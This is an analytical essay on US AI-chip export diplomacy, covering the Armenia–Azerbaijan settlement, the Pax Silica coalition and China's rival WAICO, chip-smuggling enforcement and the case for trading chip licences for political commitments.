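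The order of events supports her account, because an offer made in the summer of 2025 cannot explain concessions that Armenia had made by the spring. Armenia and Azerbaijan announced a draft peace agreement in March 2025, reportedly with major concessions (Global Voices, *Trump, Aliyev, and Pashinyan’s historic agreement*, 2025), three months before Witkoff's team wrote its memo. Ohanyan (2026), in *Peace between Armenia and Azerbaijan*, notes that both sides had agreed the treaty text before the summit, and SCEEUS's *Looking ahead* concludes that the Washington meeting mostly consolidated earlier understandings.

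Chips could still have influenced Pashinyan's remaining decisions, which were whether to initial the treaty in Washington and what to accept in the joint declaration. The declaration dealt with a transport route through Armenia to Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan cut off from the rest of the country. Azerbaijan had demanded unrestricted access, while Armenia insisted on keeping sovereignty and jurisdiction over the route. Access to chips might have made that compromise easier.

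Armenia had strong reasons to settle. In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described reducing the risk of another war as Armenia's most important goal and the main reason it was willing to compromise, given Azerbaijan's military dominance. Russia's loss of influence in the region after it invaded Ukraine also helped the peace process, according to an earlier article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A settlement would also open a trade corridor through Armenia, Azerbaijan and Turkey. The Bulwark's *Who Deserves Credit for the Armenia–Azerbaijan Peace Deal?* argued that the United States had "remarkably little influence, but a great deal of luck". That article appeared in the week of the summit, long before the Journal described the chip offer, so it probably underrates American influence somewhat.

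The chips were also part of a larger package. In the energy memorandum, the two governments planned cooperation on civil nuclear power, including small modular reactors, and investment in Armenia's electricity grid. Another memorandum covered help with border security, and the transport route could bring trade. The effect of the chips is difficult to separate from that of the rest of the package or of Trump's personal involvement.

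Azerbaijan agreed to the same settlement without getting any chips. JAMnews reports that on the day of the summit Trump suspended Section 907, a law restricting American aid to Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan had also long wanted the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to close the Minsk Process, its mediation over Karabakh. Armenia joined Azerbaijan in requesting the closure, and the organisation closed the process that autumn. A partnership charter that Azerbaijan signed during Vance's February 2026 visit mentions AI data centres, but no companies, quantities or dates. Hikmet Hajiyev, an aide to Aliyev, told the Journal, "We won the war and also wanted to achieve peace," which would mean that only Armenia needed an economic inducement.

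On this evidence, the chips probably made it easier for Pashinyan to defend a settlement he already wanted. They may have helped bring him to Washington at that time, but they are unlikely to be the main reason he made peace.

### A treaty still unsigned

The treaty was still unsigned when the Journal published its report in September 2026, although the two countries had begun trading with each other. The main obstacle is Azerbaijan's demand that Armenia remove a passage in the preamble of its constitution that refers to a Soviet-era document calling for unification with Nagorno-Karabakh. More chips for Armenia would not change Azerbaijan's position, but they might help Pashinyan persuade Armenians to accept the demand.

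Pashinyan published a draft constitution without the reference on 23 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Armenia proposes new constitution to remove preamble offending Azerbaijan*. He needs a two-thirds majority in parliament to call a referendum, so he must win over at least six opposition members, but the main opposition parties have so far rejected the draft. He has promised to resign if voters turn it down. Four months after Vance announced the larger licence, Pashinyan won the June 2026 election, which many observers saw as a vote on the peace process. But he had campaigned on much more than a data centre, and its first phase did not open until August.

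### Inducement or reward

Witkoff's memo is the best evidence that the chips were more than an afterthought, because it shows that his team was already planning to include the licences two months before the summit. It does not establish that the chips changed Armenia's decision. To show that, historians would need a record of Armenia refusing a term and then accepting it after the Americans offered the licences. Dated drafts of the joint declaration or notes of the talks could contain one.

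BIS's file on Firebird's first application would also help. If officials held the application until the leaders had met, or told Armenia they would refuse it without a settlement, the licence was part of the bargain. If they were going to approve the 6,000 chips anyway, Armenia gave up nothing for them.

When Washington settled on the larger number also matters. If Witkoff's team promised tens of thousands of chips before the summit, Armenia had a substantial inducement in August 2025. According to Armenpress' summary of the Journal's report, the United States agreed to authorise the additional GB300s after the preliminary agreement. Unless the negotiators had already promised them, most of the chips were a reward, or an attempt to help Pashinyan keep political support for the next steps.

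Commerce approved chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the same month as Firebird's first licence, and neither country was settling a war in return. The Next Web reports that Kazakhstan signed a $10 billion agreement with Firebird in June 2026. If Washington approves a similar number of chips for Kazakhstan without asking for a major political concession, Armenia might well have received its chips without the summit.

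The next Armenian application will also be informative, because nobody has published what would happen to the existing licences if the peace agreement failed. If Armenian voters reject the new constitution and American officials then refuse Firebird the further chips it needs, those officials will have made access depend on peace, regardless of what they promised in 2025.

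## Pax Silica: access through membership of a coalition

Armenia got its chips through a bilateral deal with the United States. The State Department also runs a standing coalition, Pax Silica, which is supposed to give trusted governments better access to American AI technology and make them less dependent on China. Jacob Helberg, the department's senior economic official, launched it in December 2025. Members are still subject to the chip rules, and in November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for one of the founding members.

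### What signatories undertake

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which every full member signs, is about 500 words long. These are its main points on subjects related to chips.

| Subject | What signatories declare | What the text lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technology behind the AI economy | Products, quantities or any mention of licences |
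| Minerals and energy | They encourage partnerships in refining, processing and energy | Projects, prices or promises to buy |
| Investment screening | They intend to enhance "investment security" | Sectors or investors to screen |
| Export controls | They understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" | A common list of controlled goods |

The first row is the closest the signatories come to a promise about chips, but they offer access to "trusted partners" without saying that signing makes a country a trusted partner. The word "semiconductors" appears only once in the Declaration, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 when it argued that the initiative had always been more about AI than about chips.

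The phrase "respective policies" leaves each government in charge of its own export controls. The Netherlands joined in June 2026 despite a dispute with Washington over the chipmaking machines that ASML sells to China, and nothing in the Declaration obliges the Dutch government to give way. Washington needs Dutch cooperation because only ASML makes the most advanced machines. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy reduces its bargaining power.

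None of these commitments is legally binding, and the signatories set no penalties and created no procedure for disputes. A coalition can still be useful without a treaty, as CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, was. But unlike CoCom's members, Pax Silica's members have no common list of controlled goods to enforce and cannot veto one another's sales.

Critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, according to Bean in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean still considers it the best-placed group of its kind for maintaining American leadership in technology. He likes its flexibility, because Washington can add a separate agreement with each partner based on that partner's strengths, such as refining minerals or packaging chips.

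### Who has joined

By late 2026, 26 countries and the European Union appear to have signed the Declaration.

| Joined | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| February 2026 | India |
| March 2026 | Sweden |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines |
| May 2026 | Norway |
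| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
| July 2026 | Italy |

Published totals differ slightly. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives 25 signatories in August, while Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Part of the confusion probably comes from the coalition's second summit in late June, when governments were signing both the Declaration and a separate statement on AI. Some accounts list Estonia as an observer, and others list it as a signatory.

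A few governments are only partly connected to Pax Silica. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips in question, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement but is not a formal signatory, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. Lithuania signed the AI statement in June, according to LRT's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą DI srityje* (2026). Three months later, its foreign minister was still planning to join the Declaration, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). Bahrain also signed the AI statement but not the Declaration.

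Members want different things from the coalition. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission presents the EU's signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and mentions it alongside the Chips Act 2.0, a proposed law to make the EU's chip supply more resilient. According to Startmag, Helberg dislikes the similar idea of "digital sovereignty", which he thinks could lead to "synchronized mediocrity". He wants partners to build on American technology, and the Carnegie Endowment describes Pax Silica as the front end of the effort to promote that technology.

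On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, at what Helberg called a founders' retreat. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. These were the only ten governments that had signed the original Declaration by the end of February, so an inner circle of early members may be forming, or Helberg may simply have invited the countries that joined first.

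Five of the nine US partners in this group (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. Canada was in the first tier and has not joined Pax Silica. The coalition has therefore raised the standing of some governments that the Biden administration ranked lower, but it does not entitle them to a set number of chips.

### Help with buying chips

In early 2026, State announced its most direct offer to members, a concierge service for American AI hardware (discussed in the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*). The service gives signatories logistical and advisory help in obtaining the hardware, but not permission to buy it.

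Suppose a data-centre company in Kazakhstan wants 5,000 GB300s. American diplomats could put it in touch with sellers, explain what BIS will want to know about the building and its customers, and help the Kazakh government prepare any assurance it must give. The diplomats could not issue the licence, move the company up Nvidia's queue or lower the price. Their advice helps most when a government has never handled a large chip order, because a good application avoids some delays. A Japanese company, which needs no licence and already knows the sellers, would gain very little.

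State has combined this offer with support for cryptographic verification, a way to check that shipping records are genuine. The sender uses a secret digital key to sign a record that might contain the chips' serial numbers, the buyer and the destination. Customs officers use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has since changed it, for example by altering the destination. Somebody still has to inspect the goods, because the signature protects only the record and a smuggler could remove the servers and send on an empty crate with valid papers.

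In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a project of this kind in Panama, called the Silicon Highway. It would combine signed shipping records with AI-assisted risk assessment and process qualifying cargo faster. Bean thinks real-time tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. He also notes that the second phase includes Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica, so some benefits may reach countries outside the coalition.

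The project is at an early stage. State took applications for only eight days. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed estimated total funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times wrote that the discrepancy needed explaining but did not treat it as proof that the money was missing. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to verify that anyone had won the contract.

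### Money and industrial zones

In March 2026 State announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bean names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala as proposed investors. State still had to work with Congress on the funding, and Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or State had spent. The full $250 million would be small compared with the chip trade. It would buy 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, though State does not plan to spend it on chips.

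The Philippines has the most ambitious project, a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. Philippine trade officials want it to concentrate on advanced manufacturing, not AI data centres, so it could bring many factory jobs without requiring many AI chips. The zone has also led to a dispute over sovereignty. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the United States wanted to give investors legal certainty.

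Bean saw few tangible results in the months after the June summit, apart from the AI statement, a training initiative with Stanford University and the Panama pilot. He wanted concrete investments, agreements to buy minerals or construction work by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026. He expected that if partners saw no clear benefits, the effort to keep China and Russia from dominating these technologies would suffer.

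### Members and non-members under the export rules

Signing the Declaration does not change a country's treatment under the export regulations. BIS sorts countries into groups by regulation, and a country changes groups only when BIS amends the rules. Singapore, for example, was one of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, which was partly meant to combat the unauthorised transfer of technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. BIS released its new rule in November, the day after the signing, and listed Singapore among five countries where it saw too great a risk of diversion.

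The table compares several members and non-members under the export rules in force since 19 November. It assumes that a domestic company wants advanced data-centre chips for its own country.

| Country | Signed the Declaration | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2025 | No |
| Singapore | December 2025 | Yes |
| Qatar | January 2026 | Yes |
| UAE | January 2026 | Yes, except for approved buyers such as G42 |
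| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | Yes |
| Canada | No | No |
| Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes |

A Canadian company can therefore buy the chips more easily than a Singaporean one, although Singapore is a founding member and Canada has not joined. Countries outside the coalition can also get approval for large purchases that require a licence, as Saudi Arabia and Armenia did.

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April, and BIS left it off the list that includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. This is more likely due to the relative size of the countries' data-centre industries than to the Philippines' membership. Malaysia has attracted a vast amount of data-centre investment, much of it dependent on Chinese customers, which makes it a far more obvious concern for BIS.

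The UAE is a better example of a member that gained. It joined in January 2026, and six months later BIS upgraded its export status. But Commerce attributed the upgrade largely to the country's military ties, its support in the war against Iran and its investments. State's praise for the UAE in June was also about the war. Helberg spoke of the "courage" the country had shown, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Membership may have helped the UAE's case a little, but Qatar joined in the same week and still needed a separate deal with Commerce.

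Membership could still affect individual licences. State officials can mention it when they recommend approval, and a member's government may find it easier to get a meeting with them. Companies seem to expect some advantage. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that G42 announced an assurance framework in February designed for Pax Silica's compliance demands. But State has only one vote on a licence, and neither BIS nor the appeal committees have to favour members.

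### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a second, broader document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) describes the signatories as "countries and regions". By ITIF's totals, at least ten of them had not signed the original Declaration.

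The statement is mainly about encouraging the AI industry. Its signatories support regulation that promotes innovation, and plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors. They also intend to cooperate on data centre investment and "expand access to AI compute". They will explore jointly exporting "our AI stack" to other countries. That phrase does not specify how much of the stack would be American.

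The signatories did not mention China or agree to stay out of other organisations. They also endorsed both open and closed AI models, although Chinese companies are the leading developers of open ones. A government that signed in June could reasonably have thought it was joining an effort to promote AI investment, with no obligation to take sides.

### The draft letter

In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories. According to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials wrote in the draft that countries could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Members would have access to reserved investment opportunities, and the department would exclude any country that joined China's rival organisation.

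The officials also wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "a commitment" and more than a membership subscription. That argument is weak for the governments that had signed only the AI statement. Even full members had not committed to avoiding Chinese organisations, so State would have been adding a condition after they joined.

It is unclear whether State sent the letter or how any government answered, and later events do not settle the question. In September Lithuania planned to sign the full Declaration, as State would have wanted, but it was also seeking American cooperation on minerals and defence and may have needed no persuading. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did Germany, Norway or any other country that had joined after February.

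### China's rival organisation

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members signed the agreement establishing it on 16 July 2026, three weeks after the Pax Silica summit. They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

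Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to at least 36, about as many as had signed the American AI statement.

WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, while Pax Silica is based on a short declaration and whatever arrangements the State Department makes with each partner. But China cannot offer WAICO's members large numbers of advanced chips as long as Huawei struggles to make enough for Chinese customers. For now, China's most useful offer is probably open models, which members can download without anyone's permission but still need chips to run.

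In November, BIS singled out five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, two founding members of WAICO. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason, and it treated Singapore the same way a day after Singapore had signed a new declaration with the United States. This suggests that BIS was not punishing Indonesia and Brazil for joining WAICO.

### Should members have to choose?

The State Department bases its case for exclusivity on trust. One US official told Reuters it was hard to see how a country could credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing vision. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau had already argued at the June summit that advanced semiconductors and AI infrastructure must remain in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard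 AI technologies at summit* (2026).

The argument for exclusivity is strongest for work that involves secrets. If members of the technology security group tell each other which ports smugglers use and how investigators find them, a government that also cooperates closely with Beijing might share some of that information with it. Exclusivity could also make membership more valuable. If a country can get American and Chinese investment on equally good terms, it has little reason to do anything difficult for either side.

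However, joining an international organisation does not itself deliver any chips. Whether GPUs are diverted from a data centre in Kazakhstan depends on who owns the building, who rents the machines and how often anyone checks. American officials can set conditions on all of these in a licence. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by China's Science and Technology Daily, accuses the United States of building "an exclusive small circle" and politicising the AI supply chain. China has an obvious interest in making that complaint, but governments that trade heavily with both countries may share it.

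US chip sales to China make Washington's demand harder to defend. Kyiv Post reported in December 2025 that Helberg was defending Nvidia's exports to China while presenting Pax Silica, and BIS later approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers. A small country might well ask why it should stay out of a Chinese-led organisation when the United States sells China the hardware. State could answer that selling a product under licence is different from joining a rival's institution. That is true, but the coalition is supposed to keep these chips among trusted partners.

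Countries forced to choose may also not choose the United States. Southeast Asian governments have tried to keep good relations with both sides, and the Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* suggests that they could get better terms from Washington by negotiating as a group. They might ask for investment in processing minerals as well as mining them, or for notice before Washington restricts their access to the most advanced models. Vietnam, Indonesia, Laos and Brunei have signed up to WAICO, while the Philippines and Singapore belong to Pax Silica. An ultimatum would make it harder for them to agree on a joint position, which might suit Washington, but it could also push undecided countries towards the side that asks less of them.

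On balance, State has good reason to exclude WAICO's members from work on smuggling and other sensitive subjects. Its case for extending the rule to everyone who signed the AI statement is much weaker, because the benefits it could withdraw from them are still small.

Kazakhstan is the hardest case. It joined Pax Silica on 26 June and WAICO 20 days later, and in August it was the only country in both, according to Stanciuc. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that the United States wants Kazakhstan's critical minerals and that American officials have planned an economic security zone there. Kazakhstan also borders China and has strong reason not to offend it.

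Kazakhstan also wants advanced chips for its project with Firebird, the company behind Armenia's data centre. The sellers will need licences, and State will vote on them. If American officials require Kazakhstan to leave WAICO before granting the licences, they will be using access to chips to enforce the choice described in the draft letter. Other governments will have less reason to take such a demand seriously if BIS approves the licences while Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

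## Arguments for and against trading chips for commitments

Suppose American officials refuse to license chips for Kazakhstan until it leaves China's AI organisation. The threat will fail if Kazakhstan can buy comparable chips elsewhere, and the bargain will be a poor one if Kazakhstan later breaks its word or if its membership never mattered much. The general case for GPU diplomacy has four premises:

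1. Washington controls something that other governments cannot get elsewhere.
2. Washington can hold those governments to the terms they accept.
3. The commitments are worth more to the United States than what it gives up by letting the chips go.
4. The deals serve the public interest, and they last.

### Can buyers get the chips elsewhere?

Outside China, American chip companies have little competition. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI GPUs at 88 per cent, citing a 2024 source. Nvidia has since lost much of its Chinese business.

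Huawei now appears to lead in China. Relying on the company's own data, Huawei executive Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives a projection that Huawei will have roughly 60 per cent of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. But Chinese companies cannot choose freely, because Washington bars Nvidia's best chips and Beijing discourages purchases of the weaker ones. Huawei's success at home is therefore weak evidence that a Malaysian or Kazakh company would prefer its chips.

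Huawei's chips are also slower. By Hart's rough estimates, the Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. At 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format for running models quickly, it has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026. On the 4-bit measure, they would equal about 86,000 B300s:

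600,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 86,000

That is about a sixth of the 500,000 chips a year that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reportedly stood to import, and Huawei needs most of its output for Chinese customers.

Huawei, which is trying to catch up with Nvidia, plans to launch one new AI chip in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei could weaken Washington's bargaining position well before it catches up. A government that wants 5,000 chips for its ministries and hospitals may find slower ones good enough, or may use an offer from Huawei to get easier terms from the United States. Huawei is not yet an alternative for a company that wants to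 fill a one-gigawatt data centre.

Cheap Chinese AI models compete in a different way. CNAS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and that R1 performed about as well. It also cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take 6,250 in two years. Governments satisfied with older capabilities therefore have less and less reason to make concessions for chips.

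CNAS thinks compute remains decisive because a developer with more chips can still run more experiments and serve more users. Chinese models that anyone can download also run on Nvidia hardware. These models have probably weakened American AI developers abroad more than they have weakened Washington's control over chips.

For now, the United States has strong bargaining power with buyers that want very large numbers of advanced chips, and less with small buyers. Huawei's growth will probably weaken its position with both.

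### Can Washington hold buyers to their terms?

Anyone can see whether a government has kept a commitment to sign a treaty, and American officials can visit a data centre it promised to finance in Texas. It is much harder to check that chips abroad stay in one building and serve only approved customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume officials can verify who uses the chips after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, though the controls provide no means of doing either.

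Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Departments of Commerce and Justice said in a joint statement (2026) that US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. A billion dollars would buy 40,000 chips at $25,000 each. If the charges are right, the trade is large and investigators are catching some of the smugglers.

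The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that was an Nvidia partner. Commerce began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

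In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its export blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), along with six other companies. The End-User Review Committee, on which the State Department has a vote, made the decision. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not assert that any diversion had taken place, and found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

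Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Another of the seven blacklisted companies, Apex, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and says it will fight the listing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*.

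Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. News organisations have reported suspicions that Huang spied for China, which Reuters could not verify and Beijing rejects.

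The public record so far supports a strong suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips, but not a finding that it did. The case still shows how slow enforcement can be. About two years passed between the start of the investigation and the listing, and a listing does not retrieve chips that a company already has. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for its restricted GPUs, and a Chinese national has been charged over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. At eight GPUs per server, a common number, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips.

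In 2025, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad to check on buyers. A couple of years earlier, a single officer had covered Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who inspected one site a week would see about 50 a year, and each visit would show only where the servers were that day.

A location check built into the chips could fill some of the gaps between visits. In one design, a trusted server sends a random message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

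maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

Signals travel at most 300,000 kilometres per second, so if a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of the server, too close to be on the Chinese mainland. In 2025 members of both parties in Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

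A location check cannot identify the person using the chip, who may be a customer in another country. Cloud companies' billing records are more useful for that, and Ansari rates them as ready to use now. In tests where the provider cooperates, software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against users who try to hide what they are doing. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to count a chip's calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so a project that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034.

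Built-in checks could also make American chips less attractive. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking functions in the H20, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. Other governments may also worry about hardware that communicates with a foreign server.

No device can verify that a government is keeping a political promise. The threat to withhold later deliveries works only as long as the government wants more chips and American officials are willing to lose the sale. Washington can probably hold a government to visible commitments if it releases the chips in small portions. Enforcing security promises depends largely on the police and customs officers of the country that made them. American agents could not have inspected Megaspeed as they did without Singapore's cooperation.

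### Are the commitments worth more than the chips?

A government could keep all its commitments and still have given the United States too little in return for the chips. CEPA describes the risk that the United States fails to build enough power plants and American companies come to depend on Gulf energy to train their models. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would then have long-term leverage over Washington. American companies are supposed to own most of the hardware on the planned Emirati campus, but that would be little protection if the host government controlled the electricity.

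The chips could also strengthen authoritarian governments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that advanced AI could transform intelligence and surveillance and help states develop weapons. They also warn that Gulf governments do not share American interests or values. The security terms that American officials have described publicly are mainly about keeping technology away from China, and would do little to stop a government from using its own data centre to watch its citizens. A licence could forbid such uses, but the conditions for the Gulf companies remain unpublished.

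Defenders reply that if the United States refused to sell, the buyers would turn to China. Buying chips from Huawei instead of Nvidia would not make a monarchy more democratic, and American officials would have no say over its customers or security. David Sacks, who defended the UAE agreement for the White House, argued that the Gulf sales would make American technology "the global standard" before competitors caught up.

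The argument that refusing sales sends buyers to China is hard to reconcile with the claim that buyers have nowhere else to go. If Huawei can replace Nvidia, Washington has little to bargain with, but if Huawei cannot, few buyers who are refused will turn to China, at least not soon.

Both claims can be true if they concern different years. Huawei could not supply enough chips for the Emirati campus in 2026 but might be able to supply a similar one in 2030, and a country that had spent four years building on Nvidia's software would be less likely to switch. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast of Huawei's production and on customers staying with the software they know, so it cannot justify every sale.

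Chips also lose value quickly as faster ones replace them. A peace treaty or a working system of export controls can last for decades, so trading chips for one can be a very good deal. However, the buyer keeps the buildings, power supply and trained engineers after the chips are out of date.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think American officials should choose their demands carefully. They suggest pressing the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, and pressing India to lower trade barriers, crack down on chip smuggling and buy less Russian oil and gas. They think farmers would welcome increased purchases of American soybeans, but that these would be a poor trade for cutting-edge chips.

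Officials also have to judge what a government would have done anyway. A promise to avoid Huawei equipment is worth little if the government had already ordered equipment from Ericsson. In the Armenian case, the chips probably helped a leader defend a settlement he already wanted. That help may have been useful, but it is worth less than the peace itself.

### Do the deals serve the public and last?

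Nvidia earns money from a sale whether or not the foreign government's commitment is worth anything, so it has a financial interest in the advice it gives officials about the security benefits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did much to persuade President Trump to allow chip sales to China.

A deal should be judged by whether officials with no personal stake would have accepted the same terms. Private gain alone does not make it bad, since arms manufacturers also profit from sales that serve American policy. The dispute over Emirati money and the Trump family's cryptocurrency business makes it hard to judge the UAE's terms this way, particularly as some of them are secret. Publishing them would let Congress and the public compare what each side gave, though it would not remove a conflict of interest.

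Even a deal in the public interest may not last. The US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers just before companies had to comply, reversed its block on the H20 within months, and announced a licence requirement for Singapore a day after signing a technology declaration with it.

A foreign government that has watched this has good reason to get its chips quickly and delay keeping its own promises. It may also keep a Chinese supplier as a backup. Both reduce what Washington gets from the deal.

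Ereli argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations treated access to chips as something the United States was entitled to grant or withhold. Foreign governments can therefore expect the next president to keep the licensing system, though perhaps not the terms they negotiated with the last one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that if the United States presses for every possible political and economic concession at once, it is unlikely to secure a stable lead for American technology.

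Short deals can be useful because they give American officials a chance to review a buyer's conduct before renewing its approval. The approval for the UAE's G42, for example, expires in April 2027. But a data centre takes years to pay for itself, so investors may demand higher returns if the right to buy new chips could end within months.

### Rival policies

Critics of these deals disagree about what should replace them. Some favour strict denial, which would keep nearly all advanced chips in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who oppose this policy, describe it as requiring a licence for exports anywhere in the world and refusing applications by default. Supporters hope it would give Washington control over the most powerful AI systems, reduce the risk of espionage and prevent a foreign government from seizing an American company's data centre.

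Denying access to chips has the great advantage of not relying on anyone's promises. If the chips never go to Johor or Abu Dhabi, BIS does not have to inspect buildings there, and officials cannot trade away security for an investment pledge. If future AI systems turn out to be as dangerous as some experts fear, losing a few years of sales would be minor by comparison.

Denying chips to allies would be much harder to defend. American companies need electricity in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway because they cannot get enough at home quickly. Japan and the Netherlands might respond by relaxing their own limits on chipmaking equipment for China, which would ease Huawei's greatest difficulty. A narrower policy of supplying close allies and refusing most other countries would avoid much of this damage, but the United States would still give up whatever India or the Gulf states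 might have offered.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer fixed tiers. They would expand the most favoured group to include the whole EU and countries such as Israel and Switzerland. They would also drop the 7 per cent limit on a cloud company's computing power in any one middle-tier country, because they think it did little for security. Companies would still have to keep most of their computing power at home.

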